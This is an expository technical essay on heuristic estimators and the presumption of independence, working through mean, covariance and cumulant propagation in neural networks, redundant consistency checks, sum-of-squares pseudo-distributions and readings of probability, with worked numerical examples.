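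Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues describe an algorithm by Eric Neyman that uses linear programming to achieve both linearity and respect for proofs for Boolean circuits. But its estimates shift when it receives uninformative arguments.

The list doesn't require each new argument to improve the estimate, because valid arguments can make it worse. In the square-root example, the first calculation moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, away from the true 78. That was bad luck, but someone could also do it on purpose by submitting only calculations of large digits. Letting two opponents take turns doesn't prevent this. Suppose a third of the terms in a long sum are 2 and the rest are −1, so they average zero. One side adds 2 with each argument and the other subtracts only 1, so the estimate rises as long as they keep taking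 turns. An estimate therefore depends on who chose the arguments, and the estimator has no information about that.

### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

A consistent reasoner who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the 2024 work applies this idea to heuristic estimators in one line:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

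Here the outer G uses the same arguments π to estimate the error of its own estimate, and the result should be zero. If it were 3, for example, the estimator could already have added 3 to its estimate of Y.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues develop this into two stronger conditions. Iterated estimation compares a set of arguments Π with a smaller set Π′ contained in it, and requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

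After the estimator gets the digit of √101, it estimates the sum as 90.5. If asked to predict its estimate after it also gets the digit of √102, it should again answer 90.5, even though the new estimate will turn out to be 90. The other condition, error orthogonality, requires the error in estimating Y to be unpredictable from the estimate of any other quantity X based on the same arguments or fewer. If the error tended to be positive when the estimate of X was high, adding a multiple of that estimate would improve the estimate of Y.

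Both conditions are hard to use because they require the estimator to assess its own output. A program could recognise expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and return the required answer as a special case, without its other estimates being any more reasonable. The conditions also don't specify the estimate for any simple expression, since even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

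Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over a distribution of expressions. An estimator is accurate in this sense if its errors average zero over the distribution and are uncorrelated with chosen predictors of Y. This constrains the errors across many expressions, but not the error on any particular one.

The attempt ran into trouble on simple problems. For the expected product of several jointly Gaussian variables, computing an accurate estimate as a linear combination of natural ones is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Another problem was estimating the permanent of a square matrix, which is found by multiplying the entries in each possible choice of one entry from every row and column, then adding the products. Presuming independence gives one estimate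 from the row totals, another from the column totals and a third from the grand total. Linear regression combines the three accurately, but it subtracts a multiple of the third. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the first two estimates are zero and the third is positive, so the combined estimate is negative, even though a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

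They found a more natural combination for such matrices, which multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the third estimate. It is never negative, but it isn't accurate in their sense. The choice of distribution over expressions was also arbitrary. They concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to formalise the principle, and left open what the right way would be.

### Passing means through a network

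Concrete algorithms exist for neural networks, even without a general theory. In an MLP, if the activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives weighted sums with means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. (The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], and Σ lists it for every pair of activations, with the variances on the diagonal.) This step is exact for any distribution of activations, provided μ and Σ are exact. Applying φ is harder, because the average of φ(Z) depends on the whole distribution of Z.

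Mean propagation keeps only the mean of each quantity. Christiano and colleagues wrote the original version for circuits of additions and multiplications, and it estimates the mean of a product as the product of the two means. For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian inputs, the factors have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0. The true mean is 1, because both factors contain z₂ and the mean of z₂² is 1.

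Wu and colleagues use a version that also carries one variance for the whole layer:

1. Start with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input. This is exact if the inputs are independent standard Gaussians.
2. Multiply the means by the weights. For the variance of each weighted sum, multiply the layer's single variance by the sum of the squared weights. This drops all covariances between activations.
3. Treat each weighted sum as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of φ from one-dimensional integrals. This drops everything about its distribution except the mean and variance.
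4. Average the new variances into one number, which drops the differences between units, and go on to the next layer.

The means after the final multiplication are the estimate. No input passes through the network. For a ReLU unit whose weighted sum is a standard Gaussian, step 3 gives a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and a variance of about 0.341. Wu and colleagues trace such formulas back at least to Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton, who gave them for ReLU and several other functions in 1999.

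The error from omitting covariances depends on how many units share a cause. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an extreme case in which m hidden units all copy the same Gaussian input and the output is their average. Presuming the units are independent gives an output variance of 1/m, but the true variance is 1.

### Two units with correlation 0.5

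Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussian inputs, and let two units receive the weighted sums

Z₁ = x₁ and Z₂ = ½x₁ + (√3/2)x₂.

The sums Z₁ and Z₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance and correlation are both ½. They are jointly Gaussian because both are linear functions of Gaussian inputs. All of these properties follow exactly from D and the weights.

Each is positive half the time, so the Fréchet bounds allow the frequency with which both are positive to be anything from 0 to 1/2, and presuming independence gives 1/4. The true frequency is 1/3. The inputs, plotted as a point in the plane, are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Each condition holds for half of the circle of directions. The two halves are turned 60 degrees from each other, so they overlap in 120 degrees, a third of the circle.

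To get this number from the covariance by a method that works for any φ, one needs the Hermite expansion. It rewrites φ as a sum of polynomials suited to a Gaussian variable Z with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With u = (z − μ)/σ,

φ(z) = c₀ + c₁σ He₁(u) + (c₂/2!) σ² He₂(u) + (c₃/3!) σ³ He₃(u) + …

The first few Hermite polynomials are He₁(u) = u, He₂(u) = u² − 1 and He₃(u) = u³ − 3u. Each coefficient is an average over the Gaussian,

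cₖ = E[φ(Z) Heₖ(u)] / σᵏ,

so c₀ is the mean of φ(Z). The different polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when Z is Gaussian. For two jointly Gaussian variables, moreover, each polynomial in one is correlated only with the same polynomial in the other. Multiplying the two expansions and averaging therefore leaves a single sum:

Cov[φ(Z₁), φ(Z₂)] = c₁c₁′s + (c₂c₂′/2!) s² + (c₃c₃′/3!) s³ + …

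Here s is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, and c and c′ are the coefficients for the two units. Wu and colleagues credit this formula to *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) and derive it as a special case of a more general one.

To count how often both sums are positive, let φ be the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Then c₁ = 1/√(2π), c₂ = 0 and c₃ = −1/√(2π), and with correlation ρ the series begins

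(1/2π)(ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …).

The bracket is the series for arcsin ρ. At ρ = 0.5 it equals π/6, so the covariance is 1/12 and the joint frequency is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. The first term alone gives a close estimate of 0.3296.

The answer of 1/3 depends on the joint Gaussian shape as well as the correlation. Suppose instead that Z₂ equals Z₁ on three quarters of inputs and −Z₁ on the rest, and that which case applies depends only on a part of the input independent of Z₁. Both are still standard Gaussians with correlation 0.5, but they are both positive on 3/8 of inputs. An estimator given only the means and covariances must therefore presume something about the shape of the joint distribution to compute a joint frequency.

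### Tracking every covariance

Covariance propagation carries the full matrix Σ from layer to layer. After the exact multiplication step, it treats the weighted sums as jointly Gaussian, then calculates the means, variances and covariances that φ would produce. The Alignment Research Center's work on tail risk describes the same procedure as fitting a new Gaussian at each layer. The Center notes that matching the mean and covariance gives the closest Gaussian as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that Gaussian can still be a poor fit.

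The methods differ in how they calculate the new covariances. For pairs of different units, Wu and colleagues keep only the first term of the series, c₁c₁′s. In a wide network with random weights, s for such a pair is typically of order 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer, so the terms in s² and higher powers are small. A unit's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink with width, and for the step function the first term would give a variance of 0.159 instead of the true 0.25. Wu and colleagues therefore compute variances separately, using one-dimensional integrals.

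Kuang and Lin found exact formulas for the whole sum that cover ReLU, several other functions, and layers that also add a linear function of their input to their output. They report that earlier methods instead assumed tiny covariances, zero covariance between different units, or means that were zero or very large. Their method gives the exact mean and covariance of the output for any network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs.

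With a second hidden layer, the estimates are generally no longer exact, because the activations leaving the first layer aren't Gaussian and the method replaces them with a Gaussian before computing the next layer. In an example from Kuang and Lin, a hidden unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit fires if it receives more than 3. That unit never fires, but the method estimates that it fires about 2.3 percent of the time, because a Gaussian with the hidden unit's mean of 1 and variance of 1 exceeds 3 that often.

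The replacement causes less error when the inputs vary only slightly around their mean. Kuang and Lin prove that, for smooth functions φ, the error then shrinks with the square of the input variance. They measure the error by averages of smooth functions of the output. The result doesn't cover ReLU or a yes-or-no threshold.

### Cumulants and the shape that remains

A network might have two random input bits, x₁ and x₂, and a unit that fires when they are equal. Each of these three values is 1 half the time, and any two of them are independent, so every covariance is zero. But all three are 1 whenever x₁ = x₂ = 1, which happens on 1/4 of inputs, not the 1/8 expected if all three were independent. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances can't distinguish these two cases.

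Cumulants record what is left over at each order. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. The third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is whatever is needed to make this equation true:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z) + E[Z]Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

For the three bits it is 1/8. Christiano and colleagues propose zero as the default for any cumulant that nobody has calculated. For two variables, this default gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For three or more, it extends the presumption of independence to cases where some relations between the variables are already known. Setting every cumulant above the second order to zero is the same as presuming a Gaussian distribution.

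Cumulant propagation keeps all cumulants up to a chosen order K. The multiplication by weights is again exact, with one copy of W for each variable in the cumulant. Applying φ gives new cumulants that are sums of products of Hermite coefficients and old cumulants. The algorithm drops terms that contain untracked cumulants and cuts off the infinite series. Raising K reduces what it drops but takes more computation and memory. A layer of 256 units has about 17 million third-order entries and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting every ordering separately. Wu and colleagues use a compressed representation that reduces storage by a factor of the width, and show that the method can beat sampling on wide random networks for the same amount of computation.

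The two correlated units can serve as a test. Suppose they apply ReLU to Z₁ and Z₂, giving activations h₁ and h₂, and let C be the property that h₁ + h₂ exceeds 3. The true frequency of C is easy to find because the calculation is small.

| What the estimate uses | What it presumes | Frequency of C |
|---|---|---|
| means and variances of h₁ and h₂ | zero covariance, Gaussian sum | 0.4% |
| the covariance as well | Gaussian sum | 1.3% |
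| the third cumulant as well, first correction only | no further corrections | 4.6% |
| the exact distribution | nothing | 4.2% |

The means, variances, covariance and third cumulant used here are all exact, so the errors come entirely from what each row presumes. Adding the covariance triples the estimate, but it is still less than a third of the true value. The sum has a long upper tail, which a Gaussian lacks and the third cumulant partly restores. The close agreement in the third row is partly luck, because the next term in the series, built from the same third cumulant, would lower the estimate to 2.2 percent. The sum of two ReLU units is far from Gaussian, but a sum over hundreds of weakly related units usually has a much smaller third cumulant relative to its spread, so the corrections shrink faster.

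### Tracking only the relations that matter

Most of the covariances in a large network may be negligible, so Christiano and colleagues describe a sparse version of covariance propagation. In this version, an argument is a list of pairs whose covariances are worth calculating. The algorithm sets every other covariance to zero and combines arguments by merging their lists. The same approach works for higher cumulants. The sparse version is a heuristic estimator in the full sense, because anyone who notices a relation can add it to the list and get a revised estimate.

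The algorithm lacks one of the six properties, respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list includes the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z, both 0.9. The covariance of X and Z isn't on the list, so the algorithm sets it to zero. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. The covariance of X and Z can't actually be zero, because both variables follow Y so closely that it must be at least 0.62.

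A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which presumes that X and Z are related only through Y. The estimate then becomes 0.42. Christiano and colleagues show that filling gaps this way always keeps estimates of squares non-negative in such chains. For missing higher cumulants, they knew of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. Raising negative estimates to zero would discard the information that went into them and break linearity.

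All these algorithms also need an explicit description of the input distribution. Gaussian inputs are convenient because their means and covariances are known and their higher cumulants are zero. The distribution of real prompts is known only through samples, and Wu and colleagues list handling such distributions among the open problems.

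## Where presumed independence gives the wrong frequency

Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation all reduce each layer's activations to a description simple enough to store. Wu calls such methods deduction-projection estimators (*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, 2025). Estimates for later layers can't use any information the description leaves out, though they sometimes need it.

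### A bit that the network computes twice

The Alignment Research Center, in its work on tail risk, gives a two-layer example by Thomas Read. Let h be a complicated yes-or-no function that equals 1 on half of the input distribution and has no visible pattern. The network is

layer 1: x → (x, y), where y = h(x)

layer 2: (x, y) → 1 if h(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

The first layer computes h(x) and passes the result on with x. The second layer computes h(x) again from x and checks whether the two results agree. They always do, so the output is 1 on every input.

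A layer-by-layer estimator starts with the correct distribution of x. After the first layer, it has to describe x and y together. Although x determines y, h is too complicated for the estimator to express this, so it describes x as following D and y as a separate coin toss. At the second layer, it calculates that h(x) and y are each 1 half the time. Since its description makes them independent, it estimates that they agree with frequency 0.5, when the true frequency is 1.

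| y | h(x) in layer 2 | true frequency | estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both marginal frequencies are correct, and all four joint frequencies are wrong.

Tracking a few more cumulants may not help. Suppose x consists of 20 random bits and y = h(x) is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Any 20 of the 21 values (the input bits and y) are independent, so replacing y with an unrelated coin toss would not change any cumulant below order 21. Trained networks may pose a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on a very wide two-layer network with a trained second layer, because the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones.

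We can correct the estimate without understanding h, by noticing that both layers compute the same function. In both places, we write its value as b, an unknown bit that is 1 with probability 1/2. The second layer then compares b with itself, so the estimate is 1.

To do this, an estimator has to keep track of how it obtained y when it reaches the second layer. The Center concludes that estimators must model the activations of all layers together. This takes a lot of computation even for covariances, because a network with 100 layers of 1,000 units has about 50 million pairs of units within layers but about 5 billion pairs overall.

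### Errors that repeat from layer to layer

The repeated bit also shows why errors that average zero can still ruin an estimate. On a given input, replacing y with its average makes an error of e₁ = y − 1/2. Replacing h(x) with its average in the second layer makes an error of e₂ = h(x) − 1/2. Each error averages zero over the input distribution, but the frequency with which both bits are 1 is

E[y h(x)] = 1/4 + E[e₁e₂].

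The two errors are equal on every input, either both +1/2 or both −1/2, so the last term is 1/4. A layer-by-layer estimator sets it to zero. The Alignment Research Center explains that such estimators approximate at every layer and implicitly assume that errors at different layers are uncorrelated. But the errors can be correlated if several layers process information in related ways.

The error can grow quickly with depth. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each of which recomputes h(x) and adds 1 to a running total if h(x) is 1, or subtracts 1 if it is 0. The output fires if the total reaches 100. Every layer adds the same number, so this happens whenever h(x) is 1, which is on half of all inputs. An estimator that treats each layer's bit as a new coin toss puts the frequency at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. It gets the average total exactly right at every layer, but estimates the final variance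 as 100 when the true variance is 10,000.

This kind of repetition can easily occur in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step. The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder to handle than random MLPs because their shared weights make interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance.

### Checks that cannot fail

Using one unknown bit b twice gives the right answer for Read's network, but the corrected model still treats b as unrelated to x. It therefore gives half of its probability to pairs in which b differs from h(x), even though no input produces such a pair. This causes no error until another part of the network compares b with x. If a third layer recomputes h(x) by a method that the estimator doesn't recognise, the estimator will again predict a mismatch with b half the time.

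Eric Neyman's example, in the Alignment Research Center's work on tail risk, starts from a difficulty in modeling all of a network's activations at once. The model either assigns some probability to combinations of activations that no input can produce, or assigns them none, and both choices cause problems.

If the model allows combinations of activations that no input can produce, it can be badly wrong about a network that checks its own consistency. Real activations always pass a correctly built check because they all come from an input, but the model may still predict failures. With 20 unrelated bits, each stored and later recomputed as in Read's network, it would put the chance of passing every check at about one in a million.

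Giving impossible combinations only a small probability doesn't solve this, because a network can contain many checks. If the model gives each of 1,000 checks an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing, it predicts at least one failure on 63 percent of inputs. The estimate then depends on what the network would do after a failure, even though no check ever fails. If the network would produce a harmful output after any failed check, the estimated harm rate is 63 percent, although the true rate is zero.

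Redundant checks distort estimates outside neural networks too. Wu gives an example by Mark Xu about counting valid Sudoku grids. A grid has 81 cells, and every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. A random filling satisfies each of these 27 constraints with probability 9!/9⁹, about one in a thousand. Treating all 27 as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Starting from fillings in which every box is valid, and treating the 18 row and column constraints as independent, raises the estimate to 15,218.

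Part of the remaining error comes from counting constraints that the others already guarantee. Three valid boxes side by side contain each digit exactly three times, so if two of the three rows running through them are valid, the third must be too. The same holds for columns, so six of the 18 constraints follow from the others. The estimate still includes a factor of about 1/353 for each of these six, and dropping those factors raises it to about 3 × 10¹⁹.

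A still better estimate uses the exact number of ways to fill three side-by-side boxes with valid rows, which is 948,109,639,680. This number gives the exact probability that all nine rows are valid given that the boxes are, and the probability for the columns is the same. Presuming independence only between "all rows valid" and "all columns valid" then gives 6.66 × 10²¹ grids, within 0.2 percent of the true count. The presumption works very well here once the calculation accounts for the relations among the rows and among the columns.

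### A model of possible combinations only

If the model instead gives impossible combinations zero probability, it amounts to an input distribution. We can construct this distribution by choosing, for each possible combination of activations, one input that produces it and giving that input the combination's probability. The model's estimate is the exact frequency on this distribution, though not necessarily on D.

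In the three-bit network with h₁ = x₁ AND x₂ and h₂ = x₂ AND x₃, presuming that the two hidden units are independent gives probabilities of 9/16 for neither firing, 3/16 for h₁ alone, 3/16 for h₂ alone and 1/16 for both. The estimate of 1/16 would be right if the inputs 000, 110, 011 and 111, which produce these four combinations, were drawn with those respective probabilities. But the question was about uniformly distributed inputs, and both units fire on 1/8 of those.

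Neyman's example shows that restricting the model to possible combinations can rule out the most sensible estimate, whichever distribution over those combinations we choose.

Suppose a process generates a function f on N inputs. Half the time f is 0 everywhere, and the other half it is 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. Suppose also that no quick calculation can distinguish the two cases. The Center suggests that a suitable distribution over 3-CNFs probably has these properties. A 3-CNF is a logical formula that joins clauses with AND, where each clause joins at most three variables or their negations with OR.

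A construction in a footnote by Christiano and colleagues suggests another way to make such functions. Take a one-to-one scrambling of strings of m + 1 bits that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and pick a random target string. Let f(z) be 1 if scrambling a 0 followed by z gives the target, and 0 otherwise. Exactly one string scrambles to the target. If that string starts with 0, f is 1 on exactly one of its N = 2ᵐ inputs, and if it starts with 1, f is always 0. Telling these two cases apart is therefore as hard as working out the string's first bit.

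For inputs drawn uniformly, the frequency of 1s is either 0 or 1/N. The sensible estimate is

½ × 0 + ½ × 1/N = 1/(2N).

The estimate of 1/(2N) is never the true frequency, but it is the best guess by the usual standard of average squared error. Guessing 0 is exactly right half the time, but its average squared error is twice as large. Across a thousand functions generated this way, the true frequencies and the estimates would each add up to about 500/N.

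A model restricted to possible combinations can't give this answer reliably. If f is 0 everywhere, its frequency of 1s is zero on every input distribution, so the model's estimate must be zero. A positive estimate would therefore prove that f has a 1 somewhere. If a fast estimator gave positive estimates for a good share of the functions that have a 1, it would be a fast way to identify them, and by assumption there is none. So the estimator has to return 0 for almost every function, whether or not it has a 1. It then predicts no 1s however many queries f receives, although the expected number is one half for every N random queries.

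Ordinary mathematical guesswork often produces estimates that can't be true frequencies. Christiano and colleagues discuss Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For a = 6 and n = 4, we can look at the 1,296 whole numbers from 1,297 to 2,592. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴ with b between 1 and 6, and one of them, 2,401, is a fourth power. If we presume these two properties are independent, a random number from this range has both with probability 6/1,296², or about one in 280,000. But any frequency over 1,296 equally likely numbers is a multiple of 1/1,296. The true frequency is zero, because 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power.

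### Moments that fit no distribution

To avoid this problem, the Alignment Research Center proposes no longer requiring estimates to come from a probability distribution over activations. An estimator could instead keep a list of moments, which are averages of activations and of products of activations, and calculate its answer from the list. There may be no distribution with all of those moments, but the estimator wouldn't have detected any particular contradiction. The list can include an average of 1/(2N) for f without specifying which input, if any, makes f equal 1.

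The Center mentions the sum-of-squares algorithm, a method from optimisation, as an example of what this might look like. The algorithm works with pseudo-distributions. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) describes these as generalised probability distributions that may contain negative values, provided they pass certain simple tests. In terms of moments, a pseudo-distribution of degree d assigns an average Ẽ[p] to every polynomial p of degree at most d. These averages must add up as ordinary averages do, the average of the constant 1 must be 1, and

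Ẽ[q²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most d/2.

A real distribution satisfies this last condition for polynomials of every degree, since a square is never negative.

Three units show how a list of moments can pass these tests without fitting any distribution. Let X, Y and Z each be +1 or −1, with averages of zero, and suppose the list gives Ẽ[XY] = Ẽ[YZ] = Ẽ[XZ] = −1/2. Two units disagree with frequency (1 − Ẽ[XY])/2, which is 3/4 for each pair. The average number of disagreeing pairs is then 2.25. This is impossible, because two of the three units must have the same value, so at most two pairs can disagree. Yet for any numbers a, b, c and d,

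Ẽ[(aX + bY + cZ + d)²] = ½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (a − c)²] + d²,

which is never negative. The list passes every test of degree 2.

A test of degree 4 shows the contradiction. Let q = 1 + XY + YZ + XZ. Because X², Y² and Z² equal 1, q² = 4q. The average of q² is therefore 4 × (1 − 3/2) = −2, which is impossible for a real distribution because a square is never negative.

The main benefit of stopping at a fixed degree is speed. *A Ihara-Bass Formula for Non-Boolean Matrices and Strong Refutations of Random CSPs* (2022) explains that no efficient procedure can check in general whether a list of moments comes from a real distribution. A pseudo-distribution of degree ℓ over n variables can be checked in time that grows as n raised to a power proportional to ℓ. This is still a lot of computation for a network, since 1,000 activations have about 42 billion moments of degree up to 4.

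The tests also give some protection against imaginary failures of consistency checks. Pseudo-distributions are closely tied to sum-of-squares proofs, which show that a quantity can't be negative by writing it in terms of squares. *Algorithmic Thresholds for Refuting Random Polynomial Systems* (2021) states one side of the connection: if a pseudo-distribution of degree d satisfies a set of constraints, then no sum-of-squares proof of degree d can show that the constraints contradict each other. Conversely, if such a proof shows that a consistency check always passes, every pseudo-distribution of that degree satisfying the network's constraints predicts no failures. For Read's network, the list only needs to record that y, h(x) and their product all average 1/2. The frequency of agreement is then

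1 − Ẽ[y] − Ẽ[h(x)] + 2Ẽ[y h(x)] = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1 = 1,

even though the list contains nothing about how h works.

An arbitrary list of moments doesn't have this protection. Cumulant propagation already produces lists that fit no distribution, and some fail very simple tests. Christiano and colleagues consider an activation X with mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0 and a fourth cumulant of 100. If the algorithm doesn't track the sixth cumulant and sets it to zero, it computes an average of 1,515 for X⁶. But the average of X⁴ is 103, and in any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of X⁶ must be at least the square of the average of X⁴, which is 10,609 here.

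An estimate made with a pseudo-distribution may not be a frequency under any real distribution. One can't draw sample inputs from a pseudo-distribution to see which ones cause the predicted harm. Some of the numbers may also make no sense as probabilities. In the three-unit example, the frequency with which all three units agree is the average of q/4, which is −1/8. Tests of degree 4 would exclude this, but higher degrees take more computation, and at unlimited degree every pseudo-distribution is a real distribution. An estimator that enforced all the tests, and all the facts about f and its uniformly drawn inputs, would have to return 0 or 1/N instead of 1/(2N).

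The tests don't determine a best guess either. For three units with zero averages and nothing else known, Ẽ[XY], Ẽ[YZ] and Ẽ[XZ] can all equal any one value between −1/2 and 1 and pass the tests of degree 2. Presuming independence gives 0. The sum-of-squares algorithm searches for a pseudo-distribution that meets the given constraints, but those constraints don't determine which one is the most reasonable estimate. Christiano and colleagues think that finding a heuristic estimator that respects sum-of-squares proofs would be a major step towards formalising the presumption of independence.

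## What a probability about a fixed network's structure can mean

If a function equals 1 either nowhere or on exactly one of its N inputs, its frequency is either 0 or 1/N, so the best guess of 1/(2N) cannot be its frequency. Someone who reports 1/(2N) means something else by it, and that meaning determines how they can use the number. For example, a safety team might want to check it against test runs, or use it to calculate how likely a network is to cause harm in a year of use.

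### A claim about the inputs

On the most literal reading, the probability describes D. The claim "these two units are independent" is then either true or false. It is false for the hidden units of the three-bit network, even if it was sensible to presume independence.

On this reading, 1/(2N) is wrong for every function the process can generate. If the function has a 1, the estimate is half the true frequency, and if it has none, the estimate is positive although the true frequency is zero. The error is never more than 1/(2N), but anyone concerned with rare events needs the ratio of the estimate to the true frequency to be right.

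If a claim of independence is about D and is true, it supports stronger conclusions than it would on any other reading. The product of the features' frequencies is then their joint frequency, and it applies to any number of further draws from D. Test runs can also count against the claim. If two units each fire on 1 percent of inputs and are independent, they should fire together about 100 times in a million runs, give or take 10 or 20, so a count of 300 would refute independence. No feasible number of runs can confirm a product such as 10⁻⁴⁰, so someone would have to show from the weights and D why the features are unrelated.

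Some estimates based on presumed independence concern a fixed fact about a function rather than a share of its inputs. SHA-256 is a function that turns any data into a 256-bit fingerprint. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input produces a fingerprint of all zeros. If the inputs to each step are independent, every output bit behaves like a fair coin toss, so a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the results for different inputs are also independent, the probability that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. The true share of such inputs is k/2²⁵⁶ for some fixed but unknown whole number k. The 63 percent is the probability that k is at least 1, and it can't be a frequency over inputs because k doesn't vary from one input to another.

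### An average over random formulas

1/(2N) is exactly right as an average over the class of functions that the process generates. But it describes the process, and it would be equally true whichever function the process produced.

The product rule can also give an exact class average, as the Alignment Research Center shows with 3-CNFs. A 3-CNF is a formula made of clauses joined by AND, where each clause joins three different variables, some of them negated, with OR. A random assignment of true and false to the variables makes all three parts of a given clause false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies the clause with probability 7/8. Presuming that the clauses are independent gives (7/8)^C for a formula with C clauses.

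To find the matching class, generate the formula at random. For each clause, pick three different variables and negate each one with probability 1/2. Now hold one assignment fixed and let only the formula vary. Each part of a clause is false with probability 1/2, because a coin toss decided whether to negate it, so the clause fails with probability 1/8. The coin tosses for different clauses are independent, so the assignment satisfies all C clauses with probability exactly (7/8)^C. The same is true of every other assignment. Since the order of averaging makes no difference,

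average over F of P(random z satisfies F) = average over z of P(random F is satisfied by z) = (7/8)^C,

where F is the formula and z the assignment. The left side is the expected share of satisfying assignments for a random formula. Nobody had to presume anything here, because the clauses really are independent when the assignment is fixed and the formula is random.

For one fixed formula, the product can be wrong. The Center gives this example with five variables:

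(x₁ OR NOT x₃ OR x₄) AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃ OR NOT x₅) AND (x₂ OR NOT x₄ OR x₅).

Each clause fails on 4 of the 32 assignments. The first clause can fail only when x₃ is true and the second only when x₃ is false, so they never fail together. Likewise, the first and third clauses need opposite values of x₄ to fail, and the second and third need opposite values of x₂. The three clauses therefore fail on 12 different assignments in total, leaving 20 that satisfy the formula. The true share is 20/32 = 0.625, while the product rule gives (7/8)³ ≈ 0.670.

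The product is still the average over a class that contains this formula. Keep the variables where they are and vary only which of the nine parts are negated. That gives 512 formulas:

| Satisfying assignments, out of 32 | Number of formulas |
|---|---|
| 20 | 96 |
| 21 | 192 |
| 22 | 128 |
| 23 | 96 |

The average is 21.44 out of 32, or 0.670. The Center's formula is in the lowest group because any two of its clauses share a variable that is negated in one but not the other.

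Every formula in this small class is close to the average, but in larger classes a typical member may be far from it. For random formulas with 1,000 variables and 5,000 clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹¹. Yet Josep Díaz and colleagues proved in 2009 that large random formulas with more than 4.49 clauses per variable almost never have any satisfying assignment. Nearly all of the average comes from extremely rare formulas with huge numbers of satisfying assignments. Someone who knows only the class average can therefore predict totals over enough random members, but can't conclude that most members have roughly the average frequency.

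### A gambler who cannot finish the calculation

A third reading treats the number as a degree of belief. In a footnote to his overview of the research at ARC, Winer describes subjective probability as the best guess a smart gambler with limited computing power can make about an empirical or logical fact. The gambler might give the blues a 52 percent chance of winning the next election and the trillionth digit of π a 50 percent chance of being even, and see no correlation between the two. People had computed more than a trillion digits of π by 2002, so this gambler must not have looked up the answer.

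Winer suggests that two conjectures in computer science, P ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP, might be positively correlated for such a gambler. The second is the exponential-time counterpart of the first, and it provably implies the first. A gambler who knows this and is unsure about both conjectures must treat them as positively correlated, because learning that the second is true would show that the first is true too.

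For this gambler, 1/(2N) is an expected value, the average of two frequencies, 0 and 1/N, that the gambler considers equally likely. An expected value doesn't have to be a possible value, so it doesn't matter that the function's frequency can't be 1/(2N). The expected value of a fair die roll, for example, is 3.5.

Standard probability theory does not allow for such a gambler. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A, so anything that follows logically from certain facts must have probability 1. The formula for a function f settles whether f equals 1 anywhere, so a gambler who knows the formula and obeys the rules must give the statement "f equals 1 somewhere" a probability of 0 or 1. Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, acknowledged the problem in 1967. He observed that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π could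 comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

The statistician I. J. Good accepted probabilities that change through thinking alone, which he called dynamic. He gave the example of chess, where the result of a position under perfect play is fixed, but a player's estimate of it changes as the player analyses more moves. The probability in the three-bit network changes from 1/16 to 1/8 in the same way, because the reasoner notices the shared input bit without running the network.

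Ian Hacking proposed a weaker rule in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He counted a statement as possible for a person until they know it's false, and he didn't assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. Haim Gaifman's (2004) formal version for arithmetic requires consistency only within a limited collection of statements. A person who reasons more works with a larger collection and must satisfy more constraints.

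These proposals allow an estimate of 1/(2N) but don't require it. Someone who knows only that h₁ and h₂ each fire on a quarter of inputs could consistently estimate that both fire on 1/16 of inputs, on 1/5, or on none. The presumption of independence has to be added as a further principle.

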